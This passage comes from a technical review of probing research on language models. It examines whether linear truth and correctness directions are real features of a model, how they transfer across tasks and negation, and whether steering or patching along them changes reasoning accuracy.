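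We can't conclude from these scores that Subhnil and colleagues simply used the wrong probe. Their own geometric test, which measured how far each step's hidden state was from those in correct chains on the same problem, identified the failing step with an AUROC of about 0.55. Using only the step's relative position gave an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74, depending on the model and label set.

### Comparing steps from the same prefix

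A low success rate after a step may be due to earlier mistakes. To separate the step's effect from theirs, Xiong and colleagues compare several possible next steps from the same prefix, so that the question, position and history are the same for each. In one example with 27 candidate steps, only a few did much harm. The median success rate was 0.94, and two candidates were at or below 0.5.

They used these comparisons to train a model to reject its own bad steps. A step counts as bad if it is the first where the success rate is clearly too far below the rate for the question alone. They left later steps out of the training data because the success rates there may be low only because of the earlier bad step. When the model rejects a step, it samples another from the same prefix. Further training rewarded decisions that led to correct final answers.

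| Model | Average accuracy, one ordinary chain | Random rejection | Learned rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5% | 54.5% | 64.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1% | 20.9% | 30.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7% | 60.3% | 66.8% |

Learned rejection generated 21% to 40% more tokens than a single chain. Rejecting steps at random helped much less or did harm, so the gain depends on which steps the model rejects. The same model judges the steps, using a small set of extra trained weights that change its hidden states while it judges, so a probe on the unchanged hidden states might not be able to make the same decisions.

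## Whether truth directions are features of the model or products of the probe

Training a linear probe always yields a direction, whether or not the model has a matching feature. Researchers have debated this mainly for truth directions, which they find by probing short statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." One view is that large models represent truth itself, along a direction that works across many topics. Another is that a probe learns whatever happens to separate the true statements from the false ones in its training data, so different data would give a different direction. A probe can do well on new statements of the same kind under either view, so high accuracy on them doesn't show which view is right.

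Four other tests are more informative, though each has a weakness:

| Test | Result to expect from a real feature | Why the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| New topics and wordings | The probe still works | Another property may match truth in the new data too |
| Other layers and positions | The direction stays similar, or at least transfers | The model may move the same information to a new direction |
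| Other ways of finding the direction | The directions agree | Two good classifiers can point different ways |
| Random labels | The same kind of probe fails | A property that merely matches truth also beats random labels |

Steering adds a test of whether the model uses the direction.

### From one topic to another

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained non-linear classifiers that separated true statements from false ones. This supports the claim that truth is decodable, but a non-linear classifier doesn't define a single direction. Marks and Tegmark used linear probes and tested them on statements that differed in both topic and form. They trained some probes only on comparisons of numbers, using both "larger than" and "smaller than". In LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, these probes were more than 95% accurate on statements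 about the meanings of Spanish words. The two datasets share little vocabulary, so the probes are unlikely to have relied on particular words.

A probe might still respond to how probable a statement is. For plain statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability that the largest model gave the text. For the same statements with "not", the correlation was −0.63, because the model still expects "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text that made no factual claim and ended in a likely or unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where probable statements tended to be false, so probability alone can't explain the success of the truth probes. However, the experiments can't distinguish truth from common belief, because all the curated statements are uncontroversial.

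A model might learn such a feature because it helps predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on data where true statements tend to appear with other true statements and false ones with false ones, so recognising a false statement helps the model predict what follows. The network first memorised individual facts and only much later began to separate true from false along a line. This shows one way a truth direction can arise from ordinary training, although a model trained on real text may learn one differently.

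### A search without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* introduced contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a truth direction without labels. It takes a yes-or-no question and makes two versions of it, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No". The probe gives these versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. To keep the probe from simply reading the answer word, the method first subtracts the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states, and does the same for "No". It then chooses the probe with the smallest average of

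[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second is small when at least one of them is near 0, so it penalizes a probe that always outputs 0.5. For p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The loss is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, and 0 when one is 1 and the other is 0. It doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so the experiments used whichever assignment gave the higher test accuracy.

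Across five models and ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. It also transferred between tasks, with a probe fitted on Amazon reviews averaging 71.8% on the other datasets. The probe did more than copy the model's answers. When one model's prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

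Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, object that unsupervised methods can find other prominent features instead of knowledge. This can happen because the loss formula has no term for truth. A probe could instead track any property that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether a question mentions a city. It could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 for every city question, and do the reverse for all the others. If the hidden states made this pattern readable along one direction, the probe's loss would be exactly 0, even if its answers were right only half the time. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the same weakness in terms of the subtraction step. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, which is between "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent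 difference may not be knowledge.

The transfer results partly answer this objection, because a property peculiar to one dataset would be unlikely to work on another, but they don't guarantee that the method will find truth on a new dataset. Labels solve the city problem, since learning about cities wouldn't help a probe separate true statements from false ones. They can't, however, distinguish truth from a property that matches it in every training example.

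### What "not" does to a probe

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers did not generalise to statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark suggest that a property they call close association could cause this. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first statement is true. A probe that has learned association will therefore label false negated statements as true and true ones as false.

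Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, reply that a truth direction exists but that probes trained only on affirmative statements mix it with a second one. Their account needs two directions, a general one, G, and one that depends on negation, P. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the hidden state related to truth is then

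t × G + t × s × P

True and false affirmative statements differ along G + P, and negated ones differ along G − P. A probe that uses G + P gives a negated statement the score

t × (|G|² − |P|²)

If P is longer than G, the probe labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true. If the two are equally long, it can't distinguish true negated statements from false ones. Training on both affirmative and negated statements lets a probe find G. Bürger and colleagues report that the same two directions are enough for statements joined by "and" or "or", for statements in German, and for models from several families.

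Marks and Tegmark's results also suggest that probes generalise better when trained on broader data. Adding negated city statements to the training data helped, mostly on other negated statements. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, although neither dataset contains the word "not".

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the two-direction analysis at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and G only about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, G explained more and P explained less. The model therefore seems to represent truth in two dimensions only at some layers.

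Poulis and colleagues found the reversed scores that the formula predicts in the early layers. A probe trained on plain city statements at layer 4 separated true from false statements about new cities almost perfectly. But from layer 4 to layer 10, the same kind of probe had an AUROC near 0 on negated city statements, meaning that it ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers. Testing the early probe only on plain statements about new cities would not have revealed that it wasn't detecting truth.

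### Random directions and random labels

Fabien Roger raised two further objections to contrast-consistent search in a 2023 post, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. Probes with random directions can do fairly well, and many mutually perpendicular directions can separate true from false about as well as the one the method finds.

A simple model shows how a random direction could do well. Suppose each hidden state lies at a along the truth direction if the statement is true and at −a if it is false, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe whose direction has cosine c with the truth direction then has an accuracy of Φ(a × c). A random direction in k dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/√k. With a = 5, a typical random probe is 69% accurate in 100 dimensions and 54% accurate in 2,560, while the true direction is almost always right.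 Real hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, so the baseline has to be measured with random probes on the same states. Choosing which side of the probe to label "true" based on test accuracy also raises the baseline slightly. With 400 test examples, random guessing would then average about 52%.

The same model limits what follows from the second objection. With a = 10 and 25 dimensions, we can choose 25 perpendicular directions that each have a cosine of 0.2 with the truth direction. Each is 98% accurate, although the model has only one truth direction. Finding many accurate perpendicular probes therefore shows that accuracy alone can't identify the direction the model uses, but it doesn't show that there are many truth features or that there are none. A sharper test would remove the difference between the average true state and the average false state, so that both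 groups in the training data have the same average score along every direction, and then train a new probe.

Hewitt and Liang use random labels to test for a different problem, that the probe has memorised its answers. Their control tasks give each word a fixed random label, so a probe can succeed on the test set by learning which word goes with which label. They define selectivity as the probe's score on the real task minus its score on the control task. An equivalent control for statements about cities could give each country a random label, so that every statement about France is labelled 1, for example, and every statement about Japan 0. If Poulis and colleagues' probe also did well on such labels at test time, a high score for truth would be much weaker evidence that the model itself has a truth direction.

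Control tasks don't show whether a probe is reading close association instead of truth, because such a probe would still easily score higher on the real labels than on random ones. Testing the probe on negated statements exposes that error but doesn't measure how readily it memorises, so a convincing case for a truth direction needs both tests.

### Why two good probes can point different ways

Marks and Tegmark explain why good methods can find different directions even if truth is a feature of the model. Suppose the average true state is (1, 0) and the average false state is (−1, 0), so truth lies along the first axis. The states also vary with an unrelated property, such as sentence length, which adds (−2, −2), (0, 0) or (2, 2) equally often.

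The difference between the averages points along (1, 0), which is the truth direction. Used as a classifier with its threshold at 0, it classifies only four of the six cases correctly, because sentence length shifts the score. The direction (1, −1) cancels out sentence length and classifies all six correctly, but it is 45 degrees away from the truth direction. Training for accuracy therefore favours a direction that combines truth with a correction for something else. In the larger models, Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-averages probes were about as accurate as conventionally trained ones, and steering with them usually changed the models' answers more.

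The angle between two probes is hard to interpret without checking whether each probe works on the other's data. Poulis and colleagues measured the angle and tested this transfer when they studied the effect of instructions. They compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements in a prompt that asked whether the statement was correct and ended in "Answer:". For statements of a single fact, the two directions were almost perpendicular. The bare-statement probes also lost accuracy on the prompted states, sharply at some layers for single facts and consistently for statements that required counting.

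The word "Answer:" may change the direction more than the question itself does. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but removed "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the one for bare statements. When they replaced the question with a meaningless sentence but kept "Answer:" at the end, the direction also changed, though less. At "Answer:", the model is about to output a verdict, so a probe there may partly read that upcoming word.

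### Facts, counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues also tested whether the direction persists when statements are harder to check. Their tasks included single facts about cities, counting statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names, and equations with one to three operations. Probes for simple facts became accurate from the early or middle layers, while probes for arithmetic and for counting over longer lists became accurate only in later layers.

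At layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on factual statements about cities, including negated and combined ones. This is good evidence that the model's hidden states represent arithmetic and factual truth in a partly shared way. With instructions in the prompt, the average rose to 1.0.

Transfer to harder tasks was much worse. Statements about two cities don't require real counting, since the model can check each city separately. A probe trained on these statements had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city task, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city task itself. The hidden states therefore contained information about whether the harder statements were true, but the first probe's direction missed most of it. Performance dropped as soon as a list had three cities, and longer lists made little difference after that. In arithmetic, a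 probe trained on two-operation equations stayed below 0.65 on three-operation ones.

The cause is less clear for arithmetic. With one of the instructions, even a probe trained on three-operation equations reached only 0.59 on new ones. The model may not have worked out the answer while reading the equation, which would leave nothing for any probe to find. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, and harder statements were also longer. In a reasoning chain, the model writes down its intermediate results and can read them again, so its failure to check a long equation in one pass doesn't imply that a probe will fail after each written step.

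All four models that Poulis and colleagues studied have 9 billion parameters or fewer, and none is a reasoning model. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, larger models had more general truth directions. True and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons in the 13-billion-parameter model, but along a common direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. The limits that Poulis and colleagues found may therefore differ in larger models.

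### From statements to answers in a chain

Poulis and colleagues distinguish the truth of a statement the model reads from the correctness of an answer the model produces. Zhang and colleagues studied the latter by probing intermediate answers. The table shows how well their probes transferred in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, as AUROC with calibration error in brackets.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Logic puzzles |
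|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| Logic puzzles | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

Probes moved between GSM8K and MATH with almost no loss. The GSM8K probe's score fell to 0.56 on logic puzzles, partly because the puzzles are hard for every probe, including the one trained on them. The puzzle probe scored 0.17 above guessing on them, compared with 0.06 for the GSM8K probe (about a third as much) and 0.13 for the MATH probe (about three quarters). The puzzle probe ranked answers better on all three mathematics sets than on its own puzzles. These results suggest a good deal of shared information, though the AIME scores come from only 30 problems.

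All three transferred probes had large calibration errors on AIME. The MATH probe may overestimate the chance that an AIME answer is right because far more of its training answers were right (77%, compared with 35% for AIME). The puzzle probe's errors need another explanation, since only 44% of its training answers were right. AIME states may lie further along its direction for reasons unrelated to correctness. A researcher with some labelled AIME answers could correct the probabilities by refitting b and rescaling the scores.

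Transfer still doesn't show that the shared information is correctness. Hard questions and hesitant wording could go with wrong answers in both mathematics and logic. Because the AUROCs pool answers from all the questions in a test set, a probe could raise its score by detecting which questions are hard. A direction based on success at trivia, read from the question alone, failed on mathematics, so not every correctness direction is general.

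### Choosing among supplied answers

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (August 2026) reports a larger transfer test. Detectors are trained on one multiple-choice benchmark and tested on eight, which cover subjects such as school science, common sense and story endings. The language model reads each question with each possible answer, and the detector scores the resulting hidden states. The detector succeeds on a question only if the right answer outscores every wrong one, so chance accuracy ranges from 20% to 50%, depending on the number of options.

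The plain linear probe uses one layer, and a second detector uses only the changes from layer to layer. The full method combines those changes with two simplified records of the states. One records which of 128 learned regions the final state falls in, and the other records only the directions of the states at six layers. The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B over six choices of training benchmark. The last column excludes the benchmark each detector was trained on.

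| Method | All eight benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks only |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 28.5% | 29.0% |
| Model's own answer probabilities | 55.1% | 55.3% |
| Linear probe | 59.5% | 57.2% |
| Changes between layers | 64.7% | 62.9% |
| Full method | 73.1% | 71.8% |

The linear probe transferred far above chance, but on unseen benchmarks it was only about two points better than the model's own answer probabilities, which need no training. Results also varied with the training data. A linear probe trained on HellaSwag, whose questions are about how a described event continues, scored 27.1% on MMLU's exam questions, where chance is 25%.

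The gap between 57.2% and 71.8% suggests that much of the transferable information lies outside any single direction at one layer. It doesn't show which part of that information a linear probe misses, because the full method also reads more tokens and layers and has about 5 million trained parameters. Size alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because a 25.7-million-parameter version of the second detector still did about ten points worse than the full method on a set of four benchmarks. In the paper's title, "direction" means where a hidden state points once its length is removed. The paper doesn't claim to have found one line along which right and wrong answers separate, and it cites earlier work by Azizian and colleagues in which directions fitted for different tasks were close to perpendicular.

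These benchmarks supply the answer options with each question. The model wrote no reasoning, so a "reasoning error" here means a wrong answer option. The study is therefore evidence about recognising correct answers, and only indirectly about forecasting them.

### True sentences in failing chains

Even a perfect truth direction would be a poor predictor of whether a chain will succeed. Suppose a model has to count the prime numbers from 10 to 99 and writes: "There are 90 numbers. Of these, 45 are even. Another 9 end in 5." All three sentences are true. But if the model rarely goes on to remove the multiples of 3 and 7, it will usually answer 36 instead of 21, and the continuation value is already close to zero. A false sentence, such as the arithmetic slip in the earlier algebra example, barely lowers the chance of success if the model usually corrects it.

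Suppose 95% of the sentences in successful chains are true, compared with 80% in failing ones. A probe that classified every sentence correctly as true or false would have an AUROC of only about 0.58 when predicting the final outcome from a single sentence, because most sentences in both groups are true. Counting false sentences over the whole chain would work better, but it would still miss chains like the one about primes.

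The two targets also behave differently under negation. The negation of a true statement is false, but replacing a sentence in a chain with its negation doesn't turn a 30% chance of success into a 70% one, so researchers can't apply contrast-consistent search directly to prefixes. They could add the question "Will this solution reach the right answer?" and probe the states after "Yes" and "No", since each answer makes a claim about the chain's outcome that is either true or false. But the question might lead the model to make an assessment that it doesn't make while reasoning, and the direction found after the question could differ from any direction in the original chain.

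To test whether a probe tracks the truth of the last sentence or the chain's chance of reaching a right answer, a researcher could use rollouts to find two groups of prefixes. The first group would end in a true sentence but almost never lead to a right answer, and the second would end in a false sentence but usually recover. The probe would score the first group higher if it tracks truth and the second group higher if it tracks the chance of success.

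## Testing whether the direction affects the reasoning

Researchers can't tell from a probe's score whether a model uses the direction the probe found, so they change the hidden states while the model runs and check whether its reasoning changes. Three studies have tried this with correctness directions, and none made a model reliably more accurate. Other interventions change a model's answers quite easily, but they push it towards a particular answer or solution rather than towards correctness.

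### Steering and patching

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden state at one layer, and the layers above then work with the altered state:

h′ = h + αw

The strength α sets how far the state moves, and a negative α moves it the other way. Steering always changes the probe's own score, because

w·h′ + b = (w·h + b) + α|w|²

In the earlier worked example, w was (2, −1), so |w|² is 5. Chain F had the state (0, 2) and a predicted chance of success of 0.05. Steering with α = 0.8 changes the state to (1.6, 1.2) and raises the prediction to 0.73. This increase follows from arithmetic on a stored vector, so the test is whether the model's final answer improves when it continues from the new state.

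Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one saved from another run, usually at the same layer:

h(this run) ← h(other run)

The new state is realistic because the model produced it, but patching it in transfers all of its information, including the current word and the preparation for the next one. A successful patch shows that the state contains useful information, but not which direction encodes it.

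A positive result needs a comparison with random directions of the same length, because any large enough change to the hidden states can alter the answer. Even a clear gain in accuracy wouldn't show that the direction represents correctness. Nwadike and colleagues cite studies in which steering how much a model reflects or switches approach raised its accuracy indirectly.

A null result is harder to interpret. The model may not use the signal, or the researcher may have changed the wrong token or the wrong layer, such as the final one, where almost no computation remains. The change may also have been too weak to affect the reasoning, or so strong that it damaged other information the model needed. With few test problems, random variation can hide a real effect.

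### Four attempts to repair failing chains

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, which claims that models detect their own errors, also reports four attempts to use the probe to fix them. The first was steering. The probe gives errors a high score, so Yuan and colleagues subtracted its direction:

h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

Here ŵ is w scaled to length 1. Baseline accuracy was 53% for Qwen2.5-3B and 60% for Qwen2.5-7B. At strengths from 0.5 to 5, accuracy rose by 2 to 3 percentage points for the 3B model and by 0 to 2 points for the 7B model. At a strength of 8, it fell by 6 points for the 3B model and rose by 4 points for the 7B model. If these figures come from the paper's 200 evaluation problems, a 4-point rise is a net gain of eight correct answers. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these changes and no comparison with random directions.

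The formula may have weakened the test because it multiplies the part of the state along ŵ by 1 − α. If successful and failing chains lie on opposite sides of zero, then α = 2 moves a failing chain's state from 3 to −3, as intended, but also moves a successful chain's state from −3 to 3. Damage to successful chains could then cancel any repairs to failing ones. Adding the same vector to every state would avoid this.

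The direction is doubtful for two more reasons. Yuan and colleagues trained the probe after putting the entries of h on a common scale, so its weights must be converted before they apply to the original states. The simplified code in the paper doesn't show this conversion, and without it the steering would follow a different direction. They also trained the probe at the last token of finished chains, but steering acts while the model is still writing the chain.

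In the second attempt, the probe chose among several finished solutions to the same problem. With 12 solutions each, the accuracies were as follows:

| Way of choosing | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Lowest error score from the probe | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Majority vote | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Perfect chooser | 0.88 | 0.91 |

This result is useful in practice because a majority vote needs no access to hidden states. But choosing among finished solutions only tests whether the probe can rank attempts at the same question. It can't show whether the direction affects the reasoning, because it doesn't alter any hidden state.

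In the third attempt, the model revised solutions that the probe had flagged. Revising every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points, while revising only the wrong ones raised it by 1 point. Even a perfect probe could therefore have improved accuracy very little through this procedure.

The fourth attempt was patching, which the paper treats as its strongest causal test. For problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes didn't, Yuan and colleagues took hidden states from a correct chain and put them into a new generation, either whole or blended with the existing states:

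h′ = (1 − α)h(wrong) + αh(correct)

| Change to the hidden states | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Full replacement | 35% | 33% |
| Blend, 30% from the correct chain | 52% | 20% |
| Blend, 50% from the correct chain | 0% | 7% |
| Error direction subtracted, α = 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Error direction subtracted, α = 2 | 61% | 47% |

The paper concludes that the signal is diagnostic, not causal, but the collapse to 0% is weak evidence for this. Two solutions to the same problem rarely match token by token, so a state taken from the word "so" may be inserted where the model is about to write a 7. A half-and-half blend may match neither text. Fully replacing the states with "correct" ones left 35% of the 3B model's answers right, so the half blend did more harm than full replacement. This suggests that the blended states broke the computation. That would happen whether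 or not the model uses the error direction, so the broken output doesn't show whether the signal is causal.

Subtracting the error direction comes closer to testing whether it affects the reasoning, and doing so raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. All the 7B percentages match whole numbers of answers out of 15, which would make the gain two problems. (The 3B percentages match whole numbers out of 23.) A sample this small can't show whether the direction plays a causal role, so the gain is not a clear exception to the paper's conclusion.

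### A model small enough to search throughout

Nwadike and colleagues could search far more thoroughly in their puzzle model, which has only four layers and 3 million parameters. They trained it from scratch on ChainSearch, a version of the numbers game Countdown in which the player combines some or all of six numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 can reach 425 by multiplying 10 by 50 and then subtracting 75. The model writes out every move, and writes BACK when it abandons a line of moves and returns to an earlier position. It solved 71% of its test problems.

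The paper's illustration of its exact reachability labels contains a mistake. It presents 6 × 75 = 450 as a move that makes 425 unreachable, but 425 can still be reached with 3 × 10 = 30, 50 ÷ 10 = 5, 30 − 5 = 25 and 450 − 25 = 425. If the mistake is only in the illustration, the labels are unaffected.

Having found that probes could predict the outcome (an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of a chain), Nwadike and colleagues steered with three kinds of direction: the probe's weights, the difference between the average states of the two classes, and a vector trained specifically for steering. To train this vector, v, they kept the model fixed and minimised

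−log p(right answer | text so far, h + v)

averaged over the answer's tokens and over many problems.

None of the three gave a consistent gain. In the main tests on attention heads, no setting repaired more than 5 of 256 answers. One setting with the difference of averages repaired 5 and spoiled 4, and one with the trained vector repaired 5 and spoiled 3. Steering all 22 available heads with probe directions repaired 3 and spoiled 7. For the two better settings, the upper end of the 95% interval for the net gain is about 3 percentage points, so a large improvement is unlikely. Reversing the direction didn't reliably reverse the effect, and steering at many points in the chain changed more answers but mostly spoiled them. Steering did change the length of the chains and how often the model backtracked, so the interventions were strong enough to have some effect.

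Some doubts remain about the strength of the intervention, because the experiment that varied it tried each setting on only 16 validation problems, about five of which the model would normally fail. The trained vector was also very unlikely to help the model find a solution, since the same vector was used for every problem, although each needs a different expression, and its training text already contained the model's finished search. It could learn to help the model write up a solution it had already found.

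ChainSearch shows that a direction can predict success without being useful for steering. It is weaker evidence about large reasoning models. The small model learned by copying example solutions, with no reward for right answers, and those examples sometimes backtrack when they aren't stuck. One goes BACK after 6 × 75 = 450, when 425 was still reachable. A model can copy such examples with little use of reachability in choosing when to backtrack. An estimate of its own progress may be more useful to a model trained with rewards for right answers.

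### Useful for choosing, not for generating

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin used hidden states to help decide which finished answers to trust. It ranked 614 answers to logic questions and accepted the top 70%. When the ranking used hidden states as well as surface features, 92.6% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 88.4% for surface features alone. Among about 430 accepted answers, that is roughly 32 errors instead of 50. This probe read up to the final-answer line, so the gain comes from checking answers as well as forecasting them. A probe limited to the first 48 tokens added nothing measurable once the system had four finished answers and information about which of them agreed.

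Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction to make the model generate better answers, and all failed. They included using the probe's weights, the difference between successful and unsuccessful answers, and small trained add-on networks. The most direct attempt trained such a network with a reward for success. On 12 new tasks with four answers each, 23 of the 48 steered answers were right (47.9%), compared with 22 for a random direction (45.8%) and 21 without steering (43.8%).

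These experiments could easily have missed a real effect. Several used only six tasks. The directions were added at the last token of the prompt, some at very small strengths, and their influence lasted about 32 tokens. They also came from older probes, not from the one that predicted correctness after 48 tokens.

Kirin also used a probe to decide which questions got more computation. A second pass through the model's layers raised the share of questions answered correctly at least once in two attempts from 38% to 84%, but choosing the questions with a probe worked no better than assigning the same mix of passes at random. Kirin suggests that training may never have connected the directions a probe reads to the outcomes they predict, so the model might have to be trained to connect them.

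### Steering a yes-or-no answer

Steering works much better when the direction represents a particular answer. Cox and colleagues used probes to predict a model's "yes" or "no" before it began to reason. On questions the model had answered correctly, they then steered it towards the other answer at every token after the prompt. In every model and task, this steering flipped more answers than random perpendicular directions of the same length did. At high strengths, the random directions often flipped about half of the answers, as guessing between two options would. The difference was largest in the bigger models, because random pushes affected them less.

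The reasoning often changed to fit the new answer. In one example, the unsteered model gave a true premise and the right answer. With steering, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to justify the wrong answer. In other chains, the stated facts were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them.

Cox and colleagues also steered at the tokens where the model writes its answer, so steering may have flipped some answers directly rather than by changing the reasoning. Stopping the steering just before the answer would separate these two effects. Steering had little success on the one reasoning model they tested.

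These results are good evidence that the direction affects the answer, but it isn't a correctness direction. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and "yes" is the true answer to half of them. Steering it to always answer "yes" or always answer "no" would lower its score to 50.

### Moving a solution into a direct answer

The patching experiments of Mehrafarin and colleagues transfer more information than whether a chain is correct. Each patch replaced the last hidden state of a direct-answer prompt with one from a reasoning chain about the same arithmetic problem. Without patching, Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the problems when it answered directly and 84.6% when it reasoned first. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch produced the right answer.

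A figure as high as 99.5% is easy to reach with so many patches per problem. A chain of 180 tokens read at 16 layers gives 2,880 patches, and if each had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed for 99.7% of problems. The success rate of individual patches is more informative. It averaged about 20% in the early layers and 30% in the middle and late ones, well above 8.7%. The content of the patched states also mattered. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, only 20.7% of those patches still worked.

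Some patches may transfer little more than a cue to work step by step. Patching in states from verbs and names often led the model to write out its reasoning, and this model usually solves these problems when it does so. Patching in states from a chain about a different problem would test this explanation, since those states could contain the cue but not the solution.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* turns successful patches into directions. For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the chain's states that produced the right answer when patched in, c⁺, and those that didn't, c⁻. Their best direction was

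d ∝ c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

They rotated the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point along d, without changing its length, and let the model continue. The table gives average accuracy over 25 tasks.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Direct answer, direction built for the question | 85% | 86% |
| Direct answer, average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |

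The rotated runs took about 19 tokens, compared with roughly 200 to 250 for written reasoning. But Mehrafarin and Konstas needed the answer key to build each question's direction, because they had to know which patches had produced the right answer to that question. The 85% accuracy therefore came from a method that can't solve new questions.

The direction's meaning may differ between questions. For a question whose answer is "yes", c⁺ is an average of states that made the model say "yes", and for another question it may be an average of states that made it say "no". Averaging such directions over a task would largely cancel them out, which may be why the task's average direction gave no gain. On calculations, the directions seem to do more than push the model toward a particular answer. In one arithmetic example, the model wrote four short lines in the rotated run and reached the correct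 answer, 48, while its direct answer was −40 and its full chain ended in 80.

Even so, the successful states had something in common. A probe trained on one task to predict which states would work was better than chance on another in 587 of 600 pairs of tasks. As in ChainSearch, a pattern that a probe can recognise across many problems did not come with a single direction that helps solve them. (The average direction is not the probe's own, so this doesn't test steering with the probe.)

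### What a correctness direction should do

A direction that represents correctness rather than a particular answer would have to improve accuracy both on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and on those whose correct answer is "no". Because the solution differs from one question to the next, the direction could only do this by changing how the model works, for instance by making it check a step, go back or start again.

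This makes it unclear which way to steer. A model that uses an estimate of its own success might check its work more when steered towards "failing" and stop too early when steered towards "succeeding". Steering towards success could then lower accuracy even though the model uses the signal. Kirin compares the signal to a fuel gauge, where moving the needle doesn't fill the tank, but a driver who relies on the gauge will still stop for fuel if someone moves the needle to empty. ChainSearch comes closest to testing this. Nwadike and colleagues steered in both directions and counted how often the model backtracked, but they found no common pattern.

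A better test in a large reasoning model would compare right and wrong attempts at the same question, at similar points such as the ends of steps, and exchange only the part of the state along the direction:

h′ = h + ((h(other) − h)·ŵ)ŵ

This intervention gives the state the other attempt's probe score and leaves the rest of the state unchanged, so it should do much less damage than replacing or blending whole states. The researcher would also make changes of the same size along random directions, then measure checking, backtracking and the success rate of rollouts. If the intervention changes the outcome of 15% of questions, the test needs about 730 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a net gain of 4 percentage points.
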